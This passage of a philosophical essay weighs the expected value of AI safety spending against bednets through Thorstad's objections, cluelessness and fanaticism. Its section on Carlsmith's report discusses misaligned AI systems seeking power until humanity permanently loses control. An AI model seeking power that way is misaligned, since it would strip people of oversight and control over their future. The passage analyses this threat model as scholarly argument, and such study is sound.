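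The same reply applies to Geruso and Spears. In the safe future described earlier, $100 saves 80 lives if the population holds at ten billion. Someone who gives a 1% credence to the fall in risk and, independently, 1% to the stable population should expect $100 to save 0.008 lives, a third of the bednet figure. Thorstad hopes his objections will combine in this way. But the two outcomes may not be independent, because an AI capable of ending most existential risk might also change how people live and reproduce. If the chance of a stable population, given a safe future, is 50%, the expected number rises to 0.4 lives, sixteen times the bednet figure.

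When the projected population is larger, a much smaller credence in it still yields a large expected population. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives Bostrom's figure of 10^52 future people a 0.01% chance of being right, which still leaves an expected 10^48 people. Thorstad replies in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) that 0.01% is a bold claim, because we can invent endless incompatible stories about the far future and they can't all have that probability. He would give some of them a probability of less than 10^-100.

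### The series on exaggerated risks

If only 25 billion people are still to come and AI risk is at Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 0.1%, AI safety spending saves as many lives per dollar as bednets. If AI risk is 10%, and a billion dollars still removes 1% of that risk, $100 spent on AI safety saves 2.5 lives, a hundred times as many as the same amount spent on bednets. A pessimist about risk can therefore accept the low population projections and still prefer AI safety. Thorstad argues against such pessimism in *Exaggerating the risks*, a series on his blog *Reflective Altruism*.

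Parts 2 to 5 concern climate change, which Ord gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Thorstad sees no plausible way that the expected warming could end humanity. He draws on John Halstead's report *Climate Change & Longtermism*, which puts the most likely warming at about 2.7°C and the chance of 4°C at around 5%. The chance of 6°C was once thought to be above 10%, but the report puts it well below 1%.

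One reply is that economic models of climate damage omit war and mass migration because these are hard to model. The forum post *The most important climate change uncertainty* argues that such models therefore can't be used to estimate how likely these outcomes are, but adds that this is no reason to think the risk of collapse is very high. Another reply, in a comment on Ord's *The Precipice Revisited*, is that between 2014 and 2022 the UN's climate panel lowered the temperatures at which it expects serious harm, by as much as a degree for some kinds of harm. This could offset the better news about warming. Both replies make it harder to rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000, but neither is evidence for it. In any case, climate contributes little to Ord's total of one in six, most of which comes from AI, at one in ten, and engineered pandemics.

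Parts 6 to 8 discuss Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that estimates the risk by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the ones before. By 2070:

- it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (65%)
- there will be strong incentives to build them (80%)
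- it will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that people still want to deploy (40%)
- some of the misaligned systems will seek power in ways that do great damage (65%)
- this will grow until humanity has permanently lost control (40%)
- that loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%)

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to above 10%.

Thorstad reviewed the report and gave a much lower probability. His main objection is to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He argues that even if power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, the agent won't necessarily try to take power, since trying has drawbacks, may fail, and may conflict with other things the agent wants. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will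 seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to these theorems and argues that they don't establish what the argument for catastrophe needs.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats power-seeking as close to inevitable. Carlsmith's fourth premise is weaker. It requires only that some systems, among very many, seek power in some circumstances, so it depends more on what training produces than on what all rational agents would do. Recent progress has also changed which premises matter. AI systems now carry out long projects on their own and break into well-defended computer networks, and companies plainly want to build more capable ones. If we set the first two premises to 100% and keep Carlsmith's other numbers, the product is about 10%. The remaining uncertainty is about alignment, power-seeking and loss of control, which are the targets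 of Thorstad's objections.

### Whether AI will speed up its own progress

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad explains why he doubts that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate. He chose to address this idea because two well-known philosophers, Bostrom and David Chalmers, had defended it. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that any step AI can't speed up will become a bottleneck and that physical limits will constrain hardware. In areas such as chess, he adds, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

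Ideas becoming harder to find won't necessarily slow progress if AI also supplies many more researchers, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on the hypothesis, since humanity could lose control of AI systems even if they improved at a steady pace. Faster progress would mainly leave less time to solve the alignment problem.

### Pandemics and missing arguments

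Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. Parts 9 to 11 of the series give general reasons for doubt about existential biological risk, and Part 12 examines Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates, many of which are orders of magnitude below Ord's. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)*, Thorstad (2023) examines Ord's own arguments. He accepts that accidents happen and that international controls are poor. He thinks these facts support a fear of terrible pandemics, but that Ord never explains why they imply a 1 in 30 chance of losing humanity's whole future.

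On natural pandemic risk, Thorstad writes that nobody would expect 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 to include one existential catastrophe. A reader named Steven replied that we should instead imagine 10,000 different natural pandemics, some far deadlier than COVID-19. Steven also pointed out that nobody today could have empirical evidence about the technology of 2085. Another reader answered that protective measures will improve too, and that Ord's 3% estimate still seemed ad hoc.

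Some defenders say they have a better argument but publishing it would be dangerous. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that he had asked one senior effective altruist why they didn't take the argument to the CIA, and got no response. Outsiders have little reason to raise their estimates of the risk because of an argument they can't see. But if there are good reasons for secrecy, the weakness of the published case is also less of a reason to lower them.

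### Whether thin evidence means low risk

Thorstad holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. When Pierson and Gibert asked what makes a claim extraordinary, he said he just means implausible, and that the disagreement then mostly comes down to priors, the probabilities people start with. His own prior for catastrophe is low because species often last for millions of years, humans are numerous and widely spread, and few of the supposed dangers have ever wiped out a mammal. If the prior is low and the evidence is weak, the final probability should also be low.

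That inference is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on our prior assumptions. Thin evidence lowers our estimate only if we would expect better evidence if the risk were high. Suppose we initially consider high risk and low risk equally likely. If we would find such thin evidence 10% of the time when the risk is high and 90% of the time when it is low, the probability of high risk falls from 50% to 10%. If the figures are 80% and 90%, it falls only to 47%.

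Scientists have studied climate change for decades, so if warming of three or four degrees were likely to kill everyone, somebody should have been able to show how. A lack of direct evidence that future AI and biotechnology are dangerous is weaker evidence of safety, because we'd have little direct evidence about technology that doesn't exist yet whether it was dangerous or not. The long survival of other species doesn't show that these technologies are safe either, since no earlier species had them.

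Thorstad calls another of his arguments "regression to the inscrutable". As researchers have studied asteroids, climate change and nuclear war, they have found the chance of extinction to be small, and concern has moved to dangers that are harder to study. Pierson and Gibert suggested that we should expect this, since any large remaining risk must lie where we can't rule it out. Thorstad agreed, but said that the failure of the more plausible stories should make us doubt the others too. This would be a strong point if the same people had made high estimates for each danger and been wrong every time. But Ord puts all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000, so his high estimates for AI and engineered pandemics don't come after a series of high estimates that proved wrong.

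The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, commenting on *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects that Thorstad treats his own priors as the default and asks only his opponents for arguments. Chappell finds it implausible to be confident about the limits of technology even a few centuries ahead. Neither side can prove its priors, but outside forecasts give some idea of the range. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 1% among forecasters with strong track records and 6% among subject experts. Thorstad has said that, if pressed, he would go a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's one in six, or roughly 1 in 600.

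### Lower risk and a longer future

Lowering the estimate of risk also helps longtermists, because humanity can then expect to last longer. Thorstad notes that people who argue over how high the risk is may therefore have been "arguing on behalf of their opponents". He can argue that risk is low without contradicting his objection about background risk, since that objection is addressed to people who think risk is high, but the two criticisms can't be combined into a stronger one.

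Suppose AI accounts for half of all existential risk, and a billion dollars removes a hundredth of the AI risk. The expected lives saved per $100 are then:

| Future population | Total risk 20% per century | Total risk 1 in 600 per century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten billion lives in every century | 5 | 5 |
| 25 billion births in all, halving each century | 2.1 | 0.02 |

In the first row, the smaller danger and the longer future cancel out, as in the Simple Model. Thorstad could lower the value of AI safety work in that row only by showing that AI is a smaller share of the total risk, or that money does less to reduce it. In the second row, falling fertility limits the number of future people however safe the world is, so a lower risk does leave less to gain from reducing it. AI safety falls below the 0.025 lives that $100 saves through bednets only when both the future population and the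 risk are small.

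## Choosing when long-run effects cannot be predicted

The comparison between AI safety and bednets counts only the effects that donors intend. Both ways of spending money will also have effects that nobody can foresee, and these may be far larger. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this leaves anyone who judges acts by their consequences with almost no guidance, a problem now known as cluelessness. If Lenman is right, the problem with the expected-value case is that we cannot calculate its numbers, not that they are too high.

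### Effects that cancel in expectation

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) illustrates the problem with the story of Johann Kühberger, who as a boy reportedly saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, every small decision that brought Kühberger to the river that day helped to cause the Second World War.

Greaves gives a more ordinary example in *Cluelessness* (2016). Someone stops to help an old lady across the road, which delays a few other people by a few seconds. If any of them conceive a child that day, it will almost certainly be a different child, and everything that child does will be a consequence of the decision to help. Greaves doesn't think such effects die away, because the number of people affected grows with each generation. The effects don't reliably cancel out either. If each is equally likely to be good or bad, the total behaves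 like a random walk, whose typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. A million effects, each as large as the old lady's benefit, would typically leave a total about a thousand times that benefit, either good or bad.

Greaves argues that even though we can't know which act will turn out better, we can still know which is better in expectation. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might walking past her, and we have no reason to think either act is more likely to do so. These possibilities cancel out in the calculation, leaving only the foreseeable benefit of helping her.

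This reasoning needs a principle of indifference, under which we give possibilities equal probabilities when our evidence favors none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and it can produce contradictions. If we know nothing about the color of a book, indifference between "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while indifference among ten colors gives it one tenth. Greaves thinks this matters less than Lenman supposes. In the case of the old lady, swapping the two acts turns each possibility into its exact counterpart, so there is an obvious way to divide up the possibilities.

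### Reasons that nobody can weigh

Greaves calls cases like this simple, and thinks the real difficulty lies in complex cases, where we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects. Saving children with bednets, for example, may enlarge the population, or may shrink it if parents respond by having fewer children, and studies disagree about which happens. A larger population may produce more inventions or do more damage to the environment. Foreign donors who pay for health care may also change local politics. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, adds that these effects are very unlikely to cancel neatly and will probably outweigh the short-run benefits. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, so Greaves's solution doesn't work even for the cases she calls simple.

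The standard reply is to estimate the probability of each long-run effect, however roughly, and calculate the expected value. Mogensen calls this naive, because our evidence doesn't support one exact probability over another. An alternative is to represent a person's uncertainty by a set of probability functions instead of one, an approach known as imprecise credences. For example, someone might use every probability from 20% to 80% for the claim that a larger population is good, without treating any of them as the best guess.

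Each function in the set gives its own expected values, so we need a rule for choosing when they disagree. Mogensen considers the maximality rule, on which we should prefer one act to another only if every function gives the first a higher expected value. An act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function.

Mogensen applies this rule to two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish. But even a tiny effect on the risk of extinction could matter more than either benefit, and we don't know which donation would raise that risk. If Make-A-Wish does better under at least one function in our set, we have no reason to prefer bednets, at least when these are the only options. Mogensen suspects the same holds for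 efforts to reduce existential risk, since nobody can observe whether they achieve their ultimate aim.

The philosopher Adam Elga pointed out an awkward consequence of the maximality rule. Suppose our probability for rain ranges from 20% to 80%. One bet wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and a second bet has the reverse payoffs. Each bet has an expected value between −$5 and $10, so the rule allows us to refuse both, although taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Mogensen discusses a rule that avoids this by choosing the act whose lowest expected value is highest, but it requires us to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were always correct. A third rule permits an act only if it is best on at least one probability function. This might exclude Make-A-Wish when there are other options. For example, if we fear that bednets cause overpopulation, funding family planning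 should look better than granting wishes.

Mogensen is inclined to think that effective altruists' usual rankings are right, but admits to having no decision theory that supports them while respecting the depth of our uncertainty. One could take the implausible result as evidence against such wide sets of probabilities, since similar reasoning would leave us unable to rank a charity that prevents malaria above one that spreads it. But this shows only that something in the argument is wrong, not which part. Giving up imprecise credences might not solve the problem either. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, describes the problem formally without them and still concludes that orthodox decision theory can't handle it.

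### Testing the figures for AI safety

Greaves and MacAskill reply to five versions of the objection. They accept that unforeseeable effects cancel in simple cases, but deny that funding AI safety is one of them. The money is meant to make AI safer, and they think it would be too pessimistic to insist that it is at least as likely to backfire as to succeed.

A second version is that their probabilities are arbitrary. They answer that some choices of probabilities are unreasonable even when no decisive argument rules them out. To show what a skeptic would have to believe, they combine 10^14 future lives with a 0.001% risk of AI catastrophe, and suppose that $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk. Each $100, a ten-millionth of that sum, then saves

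10^-5 × 10^-5 × 10^-7 × 10^14 = 0.001 lives

This is 100,000 times less than their restricted estimate of 100 lives, because they divide the risk by 100 and the effectiveness of the money by 1,000. They call this combination unreasonable but acknowledge that this is contentious.

In reply to the third version, which appeals to imprecise credences, they say that no reasonable set would even include a function with this result. They rightly find that less clear than the claim about a single probability function. A critic doesn't need a figure as low as 0.001. Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100, so the comparison is indeterminate if some functions in the set put AI safety above 0.025 and others below.

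One way to get below 0.025 is to keep Greaves and MacAskill's other figures but expect fewer than 25 billion future lives, a number close to the low population projections. But the expected number of lives is a probability-weighted average over every possible future, so it can't be taken from a single projection. The average stays under 25 billion only if a future of 10^14 lives has a probability below 1 in 4,000 and a future of 10^24 lives has a probability below 1 in 40 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill could fairly call probabilities that low overconfident.

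Doubt about whether the spending helps at all is harder to answer. Suppose the spending has probability p of lowering the risk by the amount Greaves and MacAskill estimate, and otherwise raises the risk by the same amount. On the restricted estimate, $100 then saves an expected 100 × (2p − 1) lives, which is two lives saved if p is 51% and two lives lost if p is 49%. Someone whose estimate of p is a range that includes both values can't rank AI safety against bednets. A larger future doesn't help, because with 10^24 lives at stake the two results are 20 billion saved and 20 billion lost.

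Such a person only has to be unable to rule out that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed, a claim Greaves and MacAskill reject. Safety research could backfire by making AI systems more useful, so that companies deploy them sooner. Still, people who try to solve a problem usually do more good than harm to their own cause, so it seems reasonable to put p somewhere above one half. How far above is a judgment about AI safety in particular, and a general argument about the distant future can't settle it.

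An indeterminate comparison would not make bednets the better choice. The figure of 0.025 leaves out their long-run effects, which Greaves and Mogensen find hard to assess. Cluelessness therefore supports global health less than Thorstad's other objections do.

Another of the five versions appeals to ambiguity aversion, a preference for gambles with known probabilities. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever color they must bet on. They might prefer bednets to AI safety for the same reason. Greaves and MacAskill think this aversion is irrational, though some philosophers defend it. They also argue that an altruist should care about ambiguity in how the world goes, not in how much difference their own money makes. Suppose you already have a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. Adding a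 $100 bet on black for the same draw removes all the ambiguity, because you win either way. Similarly, the probability of extinction is already very unclear, and they see no reason to think that pandemic preparedness makes it less clear. This is a good reply for anyone who cares about outcomes rather than their own record.

### Whether the future will be good

On the total view, preventing extinction is valuable only if future lives contain more good than bad. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) examines what follows if we don't know whether they will. The paper notes that expert political and economic forecasts fall to little better than chance within about five years, while the expected-value case assumes that lives will be good for millions of years. If we are entirely ignorant and treat a good future and an equally bad one as equally likely, the expected value of the long-term future is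 zero. The only expected benefit of preventing extinction is then saving the people alive at the time.

The paper applies this to the $250 billion biosecurity program that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assessed. The life-years at stake fall from 10^16 to 4 × 10^11, or fifty years for each of eight billion people. On the most favorable estimate of biological risk, each life-year now costs about $3,100, compared with about $100 through the best global health charities. (The preprint reports that one of its six estimates still matches the charities, but its formula gives none.)

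Slight optimism about the future restores some of the value. If the chance of a good future is 50.1%, the expected value is 0.2% of what it would be if a good future were certain. In the AI example, that reduces the restricted estimate from 100 lives per $100 to 0.2, which is still eight times the figure for bednets. *Axiological Cluelessness* concludes that 50.1% is also enough for biosecurity to beat the charities on four of the six estimates. This looks like another error, since the paper's formula gives a required probability of about 66%. Even so, the larger the future, the less confident we need to be that it will be good.

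Greaves and MacAskill also reply that some AI catastrophes would leave people alive but under the permanent control of a bad ruler or a badly designed AI. Preventing those catastrophes improves the lives of people who will exist anyway, so it is worthwhile even if the average future is bad. But this reply defends only part of the case for reducing existential risk, and the Simple Model and its variants don't measure that part because they treat every catastrophe as extinction.

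### Factors that the models leave out

Thorstad doubts that existential risk is the exception to cluelessness that many longtermists had hoped for. They reasoned that we can identify some of the dangers now, and that we don't need to know the details of the future to think it worth preserving. But leading estimates left out the difference between cumulative risk and risk per century, the background risk from other dangers, and the way populations change. If they left out three factors that matter this much, they probably left out others. On this view, we could know that an act lowers the risk of extinction and still have little idea how valuable that is. Thorstad leaves open how much weight this uncertainty should have.

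The missing factors, most obviously digital minds, which Thorstad leaves out of his population estimates, could also raise the value. Uncertainty about how large the value is tends to favor longtermists, because an estimate can rise by far more than it can fall. With a constant risk of 20% per century, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.05 lives. If some unknown factor is equally likely to multiply that by a thousand or divide it by a thousand, the expected number of lives saved is about 25.

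This works only if the unknown factor can't turn a benefit into a harm. If it is as likely to multiply the result by minus a thousand as by a thousand, the average is zero. There is also some reason to expect the next correction to be downward, since people tend to notice and publicize high estimates. But Thorstad found these three factors by looking for ones that lower the value, so they are not a fair sample of what the models omit.

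Greaves and MacAskill discuss the same worry as "conscious unawareness", which means knowing that there are relevant considerations we haven't thought of. They imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. These people might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would probably not have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a decision can be rational given what we know, even if we would choose differently if we knew more. We can add a catch-all possibility to the model for everything we have overlooked. Any better options that nobody has thought of would only increase the good we could do for the far future.

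The catch-all is the weak point, because an expected-value calculation requires an estimate of how much better or worse each act would do within it. In a 2025 series of essays on unawareness, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that we have no good basis for such estimates, so comparisons of acts by their total consequences are usually indeterminate. Greaves and MacAskill say their numbers already allow for unawareness, but they don't show how.

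### Other ways to choose

Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad have defended robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that does well enough across a wide range of scenarios instead of the one with the highest expected value. Planners use such methods for problems like water supply, where they can't agree on probabilities. It is hard to decide which scenarios to include. Distributing bednets looks robust if we consider only the next few decades, but if we include scenarios in which it slightly raises the risk of extinction, no option does well enough in all of them.

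In 2025, Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton, Anthony DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé proposed setting aside the effects we are clueless about and choosing on the basis of the rest. This gives the sensible result that bednets are better than granting wishes, since the benefit to the children is clear. But the answer can depend on how we group the effects. Suppose AI safety research makes AI systems safer but also brings them sooner. If we treat its influence on extinction risk as a single effect of unknown direction, we ignore it and fund bednets. If we treat the added safety as a separate effect that is clearly good, and ignore only the change in timing, AI safety research is easily the better choice.

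Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society unsure how to help the far future could fund research into the question, or save its money until a good opportunity appears. Lewis's phrase "credal fragility" fits this approach, since further thought could easily change a fragile probability. Greaves and MacAskill argue that longtermism would fail only if no present option helped and none was likely to be found later. But research is most useful when we can check the answers, and we cannot observe an intervention's effects a million years from now.

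Saving has a more practical problem. Greaves and MacAskill note that investments such as stocks and housing have historically returned about 7% a year after inflation, and that a 90% chance of a future government misusing the fund within a century is only about 2% a year. At 7%, $100 grows to about $87,000 in a century, or $8,700 after allowing for misuse. But they expect lower returns in future. At 3%, $100 grows to only about $190 after the same allowance, and a 20% chance of extinction reduces that to about $150. Money saved for a century also can't reduce the risk during that century, when reducing it would do the most good if the time of perils is short.

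### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Even if we had precise probabilities and knew which acts help, the expected-value case may depend on outcomes that almost certainly won't happen. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand lives for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting such tiny probabilities of enormous value decide what to do.

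Tarsney suggests measuring how fanatical a choice is by ignoring the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and seeing how much probability we have to ignore before the ranking of the options changes. On Tarsney's cautious assumptions, spending a million dollars has a 2 × 10^-14 chance of preventing extinction. Most of the expected value depends on further unlikely conditions, such as fast space settlement and very low later risk, which could bring the combined probability to 10^-18 or less. On more optimistic assumptions, the combined probability could be 10^-8 or more. Tarsney warns against taking these numbers literally, but thinks it is reasonable to worry that the case requires fanaticism.

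Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They have two replies. The first, from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, is that the alternatives are also hard to accept. Someone with a guaranteed benefit could be offered a series of trades, each for a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize. Each trade seems worth making, but if each one cuts the probability by a tenth of a percent, about 28,000 trades bring it down to one in a trillion. To avoid ending up there, they must at some point refuse to give up even a tiny amount of probability, however much larger the prize.

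Greaves and MacAskill's second reply is that the probabilities aren't so small for a whole society. They estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. People don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, when the risk of dying is about 1 in a million. At the same rate, a single donor who gives $10,000 has only a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting a catastrophe, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case is less clear for individual donors.

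The comparison with seat belts covers only the chance of averting the catastrophe, but the value of averting it may depend on a second small probability. If we rely on a 1% credence in a safe future, $1 billion has a one-in-ten-million chance of securing that future. If we also need a 1% credence in a stable population, the chance is one in a billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate, which includes a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, the combined probability is 10^-14. Relying on small credences can keep the expected value high despite Thorstad's objections about risk and population, but each one makes the case more fanatical.
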